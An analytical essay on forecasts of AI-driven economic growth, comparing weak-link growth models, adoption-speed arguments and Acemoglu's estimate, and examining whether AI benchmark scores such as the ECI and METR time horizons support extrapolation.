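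The historical scenario is therefore very close to the dividing line. Jones and Tonetti's more exact value for *Φ* is 0.95, which implies long-run growth of 19% a year, though the economy approaches that rate extremely slowly. If *σ* is 0.5, the value Jones uses in his work with Korinek, the same approximation gives a *Φ* of 1.3, so growth eventually explodes even in the historical scenario. The model is good evidence for decades of slow acceleration but much weaker evidence that growth will stay low after that.

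### The Anthropic Institute's scenarios

Korinek, Jones and colleagues wrote their paper for an institute of the AI company Anthropic. They cover a much shorter period, and turn three assumed paths of AI progress into forecasts for the American economy in 2030. They assign no probabilities to the three. To a first approximation, the rise in total factor productivity is

labour's share of income × share of tasks affected × diffusion × gain per task

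Diffusion here is the share of the affected work that people or firms do with AI. The gain per task is in natural logarithms, so 0.45 means productivity on the task is about 57% higher. In the middle scenario, the calculation is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032, a rise of about 3%.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks affected in 2030 | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Diffusion | 20% | 40% | 60% |
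| Gain per task (log) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Approximate productivity gain | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

GDP rises by more than productivity because firms also invest in the machines that take over the work. In the extreme scenario, they have 56% more capital than they would without AI. The GDP gain in that scenario could be as low as 21% if new capital were harder to obtain, and could be 43% if it were available without limit at today's cost. A shortage of computing centres or power stations can therefore limit output, as can a shortage of human labour.

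The approximation omits *σ* because, when AI affects only a small part of the economy, the total saving is the amount of work affected times the saving on each piece. The paper's exact equation includes weak links, but even in the extreme scenario they only reduce the productivity gain from 14.4 to about 12 log points. Weak links matter much more once machines do most of the work, so an economist can firmly believe in them and still accept 15% growth in 2030.

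The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI does. By the paper's estimate, AI affected 14% of tasks in mid-2026 and people used it for about a tenth of that work, or 1.4% of all work. By 2030, that share rises to 4% in the modest scenario, 12% in the substantial one and 30% in the extreme one, a 21-fold increase in three and a half years. Korinek and colleagues also surveyed 10,980 American adults, whose median answers imply that AI will raise GDP by 8.6%, close to the substantial scenario.

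The model's projections stop at 2030 largely because it includes no advances in robotics. It assumes that AI affects only cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers, and that construction, cleaning, transport and care stay as they are. That is a reasonable simplification for a few years but not for a century.

In the model, faster research also adds very little by 2030. The country spends a roughly fixed share of GDP on research, so if AI raises GDP by 5%, research spending also rises by 5%. Productivity growth then rises from 1.00% a year to at most 1.05%. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas in 2030 is just 0.6% larger than it would have been. If the extra research continued for decades, the gain would reach about 10%.

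This result is weak evidence against an intelligence explosion because the model leaves out the feedback that would cause one. In the model, new ideas make people more productive, but they don't improve AI or automate anything. Any speed-up in AI research can enter only through the assumed gain per task. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge this and call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound.

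### Removing or outrunning the weak links

If machines can do every task, *f* is 1 and neither formula gives a ceiling. Jones and Tonetti accept this, and growth in their model explodes under full automation because output can then buy labour in the form of machines. Trammell and Korinek reviewed the economic models and found that fully automating production would alone raise growth dramatically. Automated research would speed up the change but might not cause it by itself. The two sides largely agree on what full automation would do, so their dispute is mainly about whether and when it will happen.

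Stopping just short of full automation eventually makes a large difference to growth, but perhaps not within a century. In the version where people keep 3% of tasks forever, growth ultimately falls to the slow rate at which people improve. Before then, if *σ* is 0.3 and workers are free to move, output can rise 150-fold under the ceiling formula. Spread over a hundred years, that is about 5% a year on top of other growth.

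Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will probably still do some jobs for at least several decades, such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical person at general physical work around the end of this decade, and growth of at least 30% by 2040. *σ* would then stop mattering for human labour, and shortages of things like energy would become the new weak links. The evidence for this timetable is thin. The timetable assumes that METR's time horizon and similar trends carry over to physical work, but METR's tasks involve only software. Over a century, though, the argument works almost as well if the robots arrive in 2060 instead of 2030.

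Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, shows how long the delay might be. Moravec's paradox is the observation that mathematics is relatively easy for machines, while walking and handling objects, which people do without thinking, are very hard. In Bara's example, an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and computing power grows by about 22% a year. Machines can then take over the cognitive work after 11.5 years and the physical work after 92.

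That example puts full automation just inside the century, but the date depends almost entirely on how fast computing power grows. If it doubled every year, the physical work would follow after about 27 years. Bara also considers the case where no amount of computation can automate some physical tasks, and people then keep a share of income permanently. His numbers are rough guesses, and a better method of controlling robots could shrink the gap without more chips.

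Machines could also take over tasks fast enough that the remaining weak links slow growth only a little. In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation adds about *x*/(1 − *σ*) to the growth of output per worker, where *x* is the share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With *x* at 1.7% and *σ* at 0.3, that is 2.4% a year. For growth of 30%, machines would have to take over roughly 15% to 20% of the remaining human tasks every year, about ten times the historical rate. For incomes after a century to be 17 times what the old trend would give, machines would need to take over only 3% to 4% a year, close to the rate Jones and Tonetti measured in the computer industry.

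The same logic lies behind Tadepalli's condition that the human share of AI research tasks must shrink fast enough. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) similarly conclude that bottlenecks in the wider economy don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Their model links research fields in a network, and higher output also funds more research. In a simple simulation with full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors, growth becomes infinite within six years. In Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, this takes until about 2060.

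Much of this difference comes from the data behind each model. Davidson and colleagues base their simulation on recent progress in AI, while Jones and Tonetti use the history of automation in American industry. The historical record covers the whole economy, but almost all of it predates AI that can do many different kinds of work. The AI trends are recent and mostly cover software. Neither is a good basis for predicting how quickly machines will take over the hardest tasks.

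### Measuring the weak links

Most published capability trends measure the best AI systems on the tasks they do best. If AI could already do nearly all programming, a longer time horizon in programming would hardly raise the maximum possible output. Evidence that the weak links are disappearing has to come from the tasks AI does worst.

The most useful measurement would track a fixed sample of all paid work, weighting each task by what employers spend on it. Every year, researchers would record the share that machines still can't do reliably at a competitive price. A fall in that share of 1% or 2% a year would fit Jones's historical pattern, while a sustained fall of 15% or more a year would support the forecasts of explosive growth.

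The sample would also need new tasks periodically, because people find new kinds of work as machines take over the old ones. Korinek and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1987 and 2017 about one new human task appeared for every two that machines took over. A benchmark with a fixed list of tasks would omit these new ones and overstate how complete automation was.

Physical work needs its own tests, since a virtual worker can't rewire a house. These would need to put robots in unfamiliar buildings without help, and record the cost per hour as well as the success rate. The tests could start with Jones and Tonetti's list of lasting human jobs. If robots could do most of those jobs cheaply by 2040, their slower scenario would be hard to defend.

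Deciding what to work on may be the weak link in research. Jones observes that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still choose which matrix to invert. Few tasks measure this kind of judgement. One is METR's task of designing a useful test of AI systems, and every model fell short on it.

Wages could confirm the test results. In the extreme scenario, pay outside the cognitive occupations is 34% higher than it would have been without AI, because that work has become the scarce part of production. If robots later became able to do that work, the 34% gain should disappear. Total income would provide evidence much later, because Jones and Tonetti's three long-run futures look the same for most of the century.

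## The case that adoption sets the pace

Even a machine that could do every remaining human task would add nothing to output until someone used it. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades even if the models keep improving quickly.

When Narayanan and Kapoor call AI a "normal" technology, they mean that it will reach the economy by the same slow route as earlier inventions, and that people can stay in control of it along the way. They call this their median outcome and attach no probabilities to it. Many readers mistake the word "normal" for a prediction of small effects, but Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and Narayanan compares AI to the Industrial Revolution.

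### Four stages with different speeds

Narayanan divides the route into four stages in his July 2026 lecture *What will be left for us to work on?*, using programming as the example.

| Stage | Example from programming | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Large language models | Some skills are hard to test, and some knowledge exists only in practice |
| Applications | Coding agents | Products have to work reliably |
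| Early adoption | Engineers learn to supervise agents | People need time to learn |
| Adaptation | Companies write their own software instead of buying it | Organisations, laws and professions have to change |

AI methods are improving rapidly, but mostly on work that a computer can check. Much of what doctors and lawyers know is unwritten, and models can't use it until someone makes it available to them. A commenter on *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* interprets Narayanan as expecting human-level general AI only after people have used AI extensively in the real world. If that expectation is right, slow adoption also slows the improvement of methods.

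Reliability is the main obstacle for applications. An agent that scores 70% might succeed on the same 70% of tasks every time, so a company could safely give it those tasks. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on every task, making it nearly useless without supervision. Narayanan's group found that accuracy rose steeply over about two years of model releases, while reliability gained only five or ten percentage points.

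Early adoption of AI depends on habits, and access has grown much faster than use. Narayanan and Kapoor report in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used reasoning models on any given day almost a year after OpenAI added them. They also cite a survey in which the share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% to 12% in a year.

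Adaptation is the slowest stage because it often requires many parties to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the harm the delay causes. Narayanan thinks this stage takes decades and has not really begun, even in programming.

Programming provides some early evidence for the argument. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* cites a study of 100,000 developers in which AI agents increased lines of code eightfold but software releases by only 30%. Besides writing code, engineers have to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. Narayanan puts coding and debugging at perhaps a third of the job. If that third took no time, the same engineers could finish 50% more work, so a 30% gain is about what one would expect.

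Benchmarks mostly measure the first stage. In lecture slides, Narayanan says testing a model does not show whether a product built on it is useful. He and Kapoor had never predicted that capabilities would stall, so they were puzzled when their essay gained supporters after the disappointing release of GPT-5. They say a breakthrough tomorrow should not count against them either. On their view, a steeper capability trend is very weak evidence of a faster economic transformation.

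### How factories adopted electricity

The standard historical example is the electrification of American factories. Before electricity, one large steam engine powered the whole building through gears and belts. The dynamo, which generates electric current, dates from the 1870s. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with electric power and changed nothing else, and they gained little.

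The larger gains came from giving up the central engine. Electric power can go wherever a machine needs it, so owners could arrange their factories around the order of the work, as on an assembly line. They also had to train and hire people differently, and governments passed new labour laws. Narayanan says this took 40 years. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, cites the economic historian Paul David, who put the delay at nearly half a century after the dynamo's invention.

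Productivity figures also show the delay. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* reports that productivity growth was below 1.5% a year for the first 25 years after the development of the electric motor and the internal combustion engine. The rate doubled in 1915 and stayed high for ten years.

If growth rose from 1.5% to 3% for a decade, output ended up about 16% higher than it would otherwise have been. That gain is large for ten years but small for a century, and electricity was not its only cause. Electrification is good evidence that reorganising production takes decades, but much weaker evidence about how large AI's eventual effect will be, because electric motors can't do office work or research.

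The delay also varies by technology. Steam took nearly 50 years to show up in American productivity. In Britain its gains came only after 1830, because the industries that first used it were a small part of the economy, according to research cited in the IMF's *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025). The IMF finds that the gains from computing were larger and came faster than those from early steam. Robert Solow complained in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity surged about ten years later. Three technologies are too few to establish a trend, but nothing in these cases suggests that the delay is always 40 years.

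### The restatement of November 2026

By late 2026, AI was much more capable than when the essay appeared. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still hold the essay's main claim, that the pace of change in society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities.

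Kapoor and colleagues disagree with two groups. One believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will overcome every obstacle. The other treats existing professions and rules as fixed and wants AI to fit around them. In medicine, the first group expects superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and the second replies that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but ask how to make them faster, for example by testing drugs in computer simulations or by redesigning the regulators.

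If people can reform the institutions that slow AI down, then the speed of adoption is partly a political choice, which makes this argument harder to use against long-range forecasts. Kapoor and colleagues have founded a research organisation to study and loosen these bottlenecks, and they presumably hope to have some success within a century.

### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel Prize in economics in 2024, reaches a low number by a different method. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* estimates how much AI will raise total factor productivity over ten years. The calculation multiplies three quantities:

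share of tasks AI affects × share of those worth automating × cost saving on each

Acemoglu starts from a study that rated which tasks language models could help with. Weighted by economic importance, these make up 19.9% of all tasks. Many of them would cost more to automate than firms would save. An MIT study of computer vision found that automation would pay for itself within about ten years in 23% of cases. Acemoglu applies that share to AI in general and estimates that firms would use AI for 4.6% of all tasks.

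The cost saving comes from experiments with early AI tools in writing and customer service, which cut labour costs by an average of 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of the cost of the affected tasks, so the total cost falls by 15.4%. The final step is

0.046 × 0.154 = 0.0071

or 0.71% over the whole decade, about 0.07% a year. Acemoglu thinks even this is too high, because the experiments used tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Adjusting for harder tasks brings the estimate below 0.55%. The published version of the paper has slightly lower figures, 0.66% and 0.53%.

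Korinek and colleagues used nearly the same calculation for their scenarios. Their modest scenario has almost the same inputs as Acemoglu's estimate and also gives 0.7%, while their extreme scenario gives about 14%. The disagreement is about the inputs, and all of Acemoglu's describe AI as it was around 2023.

Doubling all three of his inputs would raise the result eightfold, to 5.7%. If firms automated every affected task and saved all the labour, productivity would rise by about 11%. A much larger gain would require AI to do tasks outside the original 19.9%, which the calculation rules out by holding AI's abilities roughly fixed. That assumption is debatable over ten years, and it can't hold for a hundred.

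Acemoglu doesn't extend his 0.71% estimate past the decade, so anyone who quotes it against a forecast for the next century is using it for something he never claimed. He leaves out scientific discoveries made with AI because he thinks they are unlikely to have large effects within ten years, and he gives no figure for what they might add later. His August 2026 comments to Fortune (2026) were also about the present. He said that there was little evidence of wide adoption beyond coding, and that AI still needed a lot of "detailed babysitting".

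### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

AI is software that most office workers can use on the computers and phones they already have, whereas factories had to wait for power stations, wiring and motors before they could use electricity. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* finds that people have taken up AI faster than most technologies in history, and that newer technologies have generally spread faster than older ones. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming found that people adopted AI at work faster than they had adopted the personal computer, although AI assisted with at most 7% of working hours in late 2024.

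Narayanan and Kapoor reply that instant delivery removes only one of the barriers and has probably sped up diffusion only slightly. They suggest that AI adoption feels much faster because people must decide whether to use each new capability as soon as they hear of it. In the 1990s, people had several years to get used to the internet while computer prices fell, before they bought one.

Adoption seems likely to set the pace for the first few years. A hundred million people can try a chatbot in two months without any firm changing how it works. But reorganisation may not take as long as it did for electricity, since much of that delay came from physical equipment. An insurance company can change how it handles claims without putting up a new building. Hospitals and steelworks have less freedom to reorganise because they depend more on their buildings and equipment.

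AI may also help with its own adoption. Some of the barriers Narayanan lists are office work, such as connecting AI to a company's old software or writing down what experienced staff know. Better agents should do more of this work, whereas electric motors could not rewire the factories that adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many limits lie outside the AI system, so improving its design can't remove them. Their examples are strongest where the limit is a law or a waiting time. A clinical trial may need thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years, however well the drug is designed. Their answer is much less convincing for software integration, and nobody has measured how much of the delay falls into each category.

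New firms could avoid reorganisation by building around AI from the start. If such firms have 1% of an industry's sales, and the ratio of their sales to older firms' sales grows by 20% a year, they would reach half of the market in 25 years. At 50% a year it would take 11 years, and at 10% it would take 48. So competition can work slowly enough to fit Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable and still replace most of an industry within a lifetime.

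There is little evidence yet on how large the advantage is. *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t* mentions investors who buy dental practices and accounting firms to rebuild them around AI, but says it is too early to tell whether this works. New firms also face the same licensing rules and cautious customers as old ones.

### Can adoption stay slow for a hundred years?

A fixed delay in adopting AI and a limit on the rate of adoption have different effects over a century. Suppose firms are always 30 years behind the best AI. The economy of 2126 would then run on the AI of 2096, and growth would be just as fast as without the delay, only later. Now suppose firms can absorb only half a year of AI progress each year. After a century they would have absorbed 50 years of it, and faster AI progress would add to the backlog without speeding up adoption.

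Narayanan and Kapoor describe speed limits, so the second case is closer to their view. In that case, growth could stay well below 30% a year indefinitely, but the total change would not necessarily be small. A century has room for two and a half consecutive 40-year reorganisations, each as long as the electrical one. For AI to multiply incomes 17-fold on top of the old trend, each reorganisation would have to roughly triple them. Electricity did nothing like that, but AI that can do most office work might.

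*AI is not normal technology*, an essay on LessWrong, grants that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. This is a good point, because we can infer a lot about the next ten years from how slowly institutions change, but very little about the economy in fifty years, when most of today's managers and regulators will have retired.

Narayanan and Kapoor largely decline to forecast that far ahead. They expect their framework to need revision eventually, and in their original essay they write "We do not know" about what comes after the world it describes. They compare predicting it to predicting computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. When the *AI 2027* forecasters press them to describe 2035 or 2045, they reply that such scenarios make sense only within the forecasters' worldview.

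Narayanan and Kapoor have some evidence for this caution. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo published a forecast of AI's development up to 2026. They found its technical predictions remarkably accurate and its predictions about society mostly wrong, and Kokotajlo conceded the second point. If social effects are so hard to predict over five years, a capability trend should be of little use for predicting the economy of 2100, whether the expected change is large or small.

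Their statements about the long run have nevertheless become more definite. *AGI is not a milestone*, from May 2025, calls even a long-term transformation of the economy uncertain. In July 2026 Narayanan said that economically transformative AI is going to happen, through changes over the next couple of decades. He said today's models already have the necessary potential, so the transformation would come even if they stopped improving. His forecast therefore does not rely on extrapolating any capability trend.

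Narayanan says the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI improving itself. He and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if self-improvement arrives. But they don't expect self-improvement alone to change the economy quickly, because a better model still has to pass through the other three stages.

The rest of their answer is a recommendation. They expect people to spend more and more of their work supervising AI, much as a crane operator controls a machine that does the lifting. If the law always requires a responsible person, output per worker can grow only as fast as the amount of AI that one person can oversee. Narayanan regards a future in which AI systems own and run companies as dystopian, even if the systems are well behaved, and he wants governments to prevent it.

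Such a rule would have to last a hundred years despite the competition between countries that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Narayanan says his preferred future is something to work towards and is not guaranteed. He also allows that in some distant future people may no longer be able to keep ahead of AI systems working alone.

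## Whether test scores are a scale that can be extrapolated

All four views assume that AI capability is improving at some pace, even where they disagree about its economic effects. To measure that pace, a forecaster has to compare the size of this year's gains with last year's. A ranking of models doesn't show the size of gains, and it is doubtful whether any AI test allows the comparison.

### What a thermometer adds to a ranking

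Someone who puts a hand into three bowls of water can rank them from coldest to hottest. This ranking is an ordinal scale, which doesn't show how much hotter one bowl is than the next. Celsius is an interval scale, so the step from 10 to 20 degrees is the same size as the step from 20 to 30. Unlike Celsius, the Kelvin scale has a true zero, because it starts at absolute zero, the lowest possible temperature. That makes it a ratio scale, on which 400 kelvin is twice as hot as 200.

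*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) classifies scales by how far one can relabel them without losing information. An interval scale allows a new zero and a new unit, such as when converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. An ordinal scale allows any relabelling that keeps the order, even if it stretches some gaps more than others. Stretching the gaps at the top makes steady progress look like it is accelerating, and squeezing them makes it look like it is slowing. Claims that progress is accelerating or slowing therefore require an interval scale. Claims that it is exponential require a ratio scale, because exponential growth means multiplying by the same factor every year.

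Test scores are fairly good for ranking models. *Position* (2025), a paper that opposes testing AI with exams written for people, cites an experiment in which Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two well-known image-recognition benchmarks. The models ranked in the same order on the new tests, but their accuracy scores changed.

### One record, three shapes

Ho and colleagues give a formula for converting their capability score *C*, which Epoch AI later rescaled into the ECI, into a time horizon in minutes:

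time horizon = e^(3.69*C* − 4.58)

It accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. On this scale, the best models gained about 0.55 units a year. The table shows a hypothetical model that starts at GPT-4's level and gains exactly 0.55 units a year. The last column gives its score on one benchmark, with a difficulty chosen for illustration.

| Year | Capability score | Time horizon | Score on one benchmark |
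|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 10% |
| 1 | 2.15 | 29 minutes | 50% |
| 2 | 2.70 | 3.6 hours | 90% |
| 3 | 3.25 | 28 hours | 99% |

In a hypothetical example, the capability score rises steadily while the time horizon grows 7.6-fold every year. The benchmark score gains 40 points, then another 40, then 9, so progress appears to have stalled. The real ECI and time horizon curves are related in the same way as the capability score and time horizon in the example, so neither is evidence against the other.

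Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, point out that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models correctly, without requiring the size of the gaps between scores to mean anything. They found that whether cheap models will catch up with expensive ones depends on the metric. If an expensive model cuts its error rate tenfold every year and a cheap one does so every two years, their accuracies are 99% and 90% after two years, and 99.9999% and 99.9% after six. By then the cheap model has almost caught up in accuracy but has gone from one nine of reliability behind to three.

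The right way of counting can depend on the user. In the paper's example, a software engineer who checks an agent's work every few hours will eventually notice little difference between the models, while an engineer who wants to hand over longer and longer tasks will keep gaining from the better one.

### Where the index gets its intervals

Epoch AI treats the ECI as an interval scale, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. Epoch AI adds that other things people care about may not change linearly with ECI scores.

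The equal intervals come from the equation that links capability to test results:

score = *σ*(*α*(*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and *α* is its steepness, or how sharply scores rise with capability. Here *σ* is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%, and not the elasticity of substitution. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%.

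If *α* is 1, a score of 27% puts a model one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, and a score of 88% puts it two units above. The shape of *σ* alone determines these distances. Because the logistic curve flattens towards the top, going from 88% to 98% counts as 4.7 times as much progress as going from 50% to 60%. If *σ* were a straight line, the two gains would count equally.

We can't tell from the benchmark results which shape is right. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which explained 86.8% of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4% for the logistic curve.

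In practice, the choice of curve mostly affects details like the gap between two neighbouring releases. The broad picture is so stable that the models' ranks alone correlate at about 0.97 with their ECI values. This suggests the order is reliable, but it also makes the speed of progress harder to infer from the chart, because rank is a bad measure of speed. For example, a company that splits one large improvement into ten small releases climbs ten places instead of one.

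### Tests that change along with the models

People also design benchmarks around current models. METR (2026) explains in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon* that it mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do within a year or two.

*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on LessWrong, compares two ways to write a test of 1,000 questions. A narrow test, whose questions are all about equally hard, detects small improvements, but only in models near that level. A broad test, whose questions vary widely in difficulty, works for many more models but measures each of them less precisely. For models near the narrow test's level, a small gain in ability raises the score much more on that test than on the broad one. If designers switched from broad tests to narrow ones while AI improved steadily, raw scores would start to rise faster.

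The ECI's steepness parameter should correct for this, but only if scores on every benchmark follow the same S-shaped curve, apart from shifting and stretching. Without that assumption, the results determine little more than the order of the models.

This casts some doubt on the speed-up of 2024. Reasoning models appeared that year, but so did many new benchmarks in mathematics, programming and multi-step reasoning, where reasoning models do best. The ECI estimates that benchmarks released since then are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones.

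METR's test similarly joins two kinds of task. Roughly the easiest quarter are single short actions, and most of the rest require many steps in a row. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, and raising its accuracy per step to 98% raises its completion rate to 67%. The time horizon began to rise faster at about the point where models moved from the short actions to the long tasks. The speed-ups in the ECI and the time horizon may therefore partly reflect the same change in testing, in which case neither independently confirms the other.

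Ho and colleagues ran checks that count against the simplest version of this worry. When they used random subsets of the benchmarks, the yearly gain nearly always stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units. Estimated capability was only 0.12 units higher on benchmarks whose results AI companies publish than on other benchmarks, a difference that could be due to chance. But random subsets of one collection share its tilt towards reasoning, so these checks don't rule out a common cause. Their method for detecting accelerations also wrongly found a speed-up 38% of the time, on average, in simulated data where progress was steady.

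METR's estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled since October 2025 relies on an index of the same kind. A scale that halved every gap above the October level would rank the models in the same order but show almost no speed-up. Nobody has a good reason to prefer that scale, but the ranking alone can't exclude it, so METR was right to look for evidence beyond the scores.

### If capability were measured in hours

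*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the time horizon, which is measured in hours, because the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Hours have a true zero and equal units, which makes them a ratio scale for time but not necessarily for ability.

METR's corrected time horizon estimates are about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out less than three months later. If capability were proportional to hours, this update to an existing model would have added more capability than all earlier progress in AI combined, which is hard to believe.

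The estimate for Opus 4.6 is unusually uncertain, and on the 80% horizon its increase is only about 40% as large as all earlier gains combined. But the odd result doesn't depend on one model. Each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined, so at the pace since 2023, AI progress measured by the horizon would match its entire past every 131 days.

The same difficulty arises with older models. On METR's January estimates, the horizon grew by about 3.5 hours between GPT-4 and GPT-5. It can't have grown by more than 3.5 minutes between GPT-3 and GPT-4, because that was GPT-4's total, so the later jump was at least 60 times as large. On Ho and colleagues' scale, it was about 1.6 times as large. They add that the later jump impressed many people less than the earlier one did, perhaps because so many other models came out between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

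The exponential growth of the time horizon may have more to do with how long harder tasks take people than with how AI improves. Someone who solves a school algebra problem in a minute might need an hour for one from a university course and weeks for one from a doctoral exam. If each step up in difficulty multiplies the time a person needs, then a model that advances through the steps at a steady pace will have an exponentially growing horizon. METR's data fit this explanation, since the share of tasks completed rises by about six percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. One could reply that employers pay for hours, not steps of difficulty, so the exponential version is the one that matters to the economy. The data are compatible with both readings.

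### How far METR's choices move the horizon

In *Impact of modeling assumptions on time horizon results*, METR (2026) calculates how much the time horizon estimates for recent models would change under other reasonable modeling assumptions.

| Change | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Other curve shapes | Up to 35% lower | Up to 100% higher |
| Allowing for errors in task lengths | About 30% lower (range 0–60%) | About 20% higher (range 0–50%) |
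| Capping task lengths at 8 hours | 10–15% lower | Little change |
| Leaving out publicly available tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6, mostly within 5–10% for others | Mostly lower |
| Fixing the fitting mistake found in March | Up to 20% lower | Generally higher |

METR considers the selection of tasks a bigger source of uncertainty than any of these, since it can often change a model's time horizon by a factor of two in either direction. *How to game the METR plot* notes that most of the progress in 2025 was in the range of one to four hours, where the original suite had only 14 tasks.

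If Opus 4.6 had passed the few tasks shorter than 15 minutes that it failed, its 50% horizon would have fallen from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so it drops to 50% at a longer task length. Because a better record can produce a lower number, the 50% horizon may not even rank models correctly when it is near the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

When METR left out the public tasks and allowed for errors in task lengths, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell to about 5 hours 20 minutes. This is near the bottom of METR's published interval, and using it would slow the estimated growth only modestly.

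### Forecasting a threshold instead of a speed

Equal gains in test scores may not represent equal gains in capability, but forecasters can avoid much of this problem by asking when AI will pass a stated threshold. A trend in scores can support that forecast if someone knows which score corresponds to the threshold and scores rise in a regular way.

METR defends the time horizon by arguing that the most important numbers were the slope of the long-run trend and the date when the trend would reach 167 working hours, or about a month of work. The original extrapolation put that date at 2030. METR considered the exact horizon of any one model much less important.

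For this purpose, even large errors delay the projected date only modestly. Going from 12 hours to 167 takes 3.8 doublings. At 131 days per doubling, AI would reach 167 hours in mid-2027. Starting from 5 hours 20 minutes adds about five months. With both the lower starting point and the slower long-run pace of 196 days per doubling, the date is late 2028.

The same arithmetic applies to work at which AI is further behind. METR found that time horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. If both improve at the long-run pace, computer use lags behind software by about three to three and a half years, which hardly matters over a century.

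This defence works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI, and sometimes they aren't. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate. Price should be a decent stand-in for an engineer's hours, and METR doesn't know why it failed to predict success.

Saturation weakens the defence further. The 167-hour mark is about ten times the longest horizon METR can reliably measure with its old suite, and nobody has checked the conversion from ECI points at that length. METR's November suite may extend the range for a while.

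Hours also become vague as a unit when tasks get very long. Most work that takes people months involves colleagues, while METR's tasks are self-contained. A three-year horizon could mean completing a three-year project with the usual feedback from a manager, or doing it with no help at all, and METR has no tasks that would show which is meant. *The "Length" of "Horizons"* doubts that every kind of difficulty can be converted into time. Its example is the discovery of the laws of electromagnetism, which an average physicist of the period might not have made in any number of hours.

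The larger problem for forecasting the next century's economy is that nobody knows which horizon, if any, would let machines do nearly all paid work.

### Measures in dollars

Money has a true zero and equal units, and firms already use it to decide between a person and a machine. METR (2026), in *Metrics of Agent Ability*, reviews several measures of this kind. One of the simplest is the cost of a completed job:

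cost per completed job = cost of one attempt / chance of success

If an AI attempt costs $20 and succeeds 40% of the time, a completed job costs $50 on average. A person who charges $150 an hour and needs two hours costs $300, six times as much. METR notes that this kind of cost ratio remains useful after AI outperforms people at every budget, when several other comparisons with people stop being useful.

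The formula assumes that a failed attempt doesn't change the next one's chance of success, and that recognising a failure takes no time or money. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its horizon, and no number of retries would have completed them.

*Expenditure Horizon* (METR, 2026) proposes another measure, the budget above which people are better value than AI. METR tested it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. From interviews with two experienced contributors, METR estimated that a further 1% improvement takes about 16 hours of work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR then had AI agents try to improve on a record of about 86 seconds. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when METR repeated the measurements, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real ones. The budget above which people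 were better value ranged from zero to about $3,000.

These results are easier to interpret than an ECI score, but they cover only one problem and rely on a very rough estimate of human costs. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a setup that spent less on experiments could have been much cheaper.

Dollar measures would also show how much of a rising trend comes from higher spending. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested agents with a range of computing budgets and concluded that capability is a curve rather than a single score. Ord points out that if running costs grow faster than time horizons, the best systems become less competitive with people even as their horizons lengthen.

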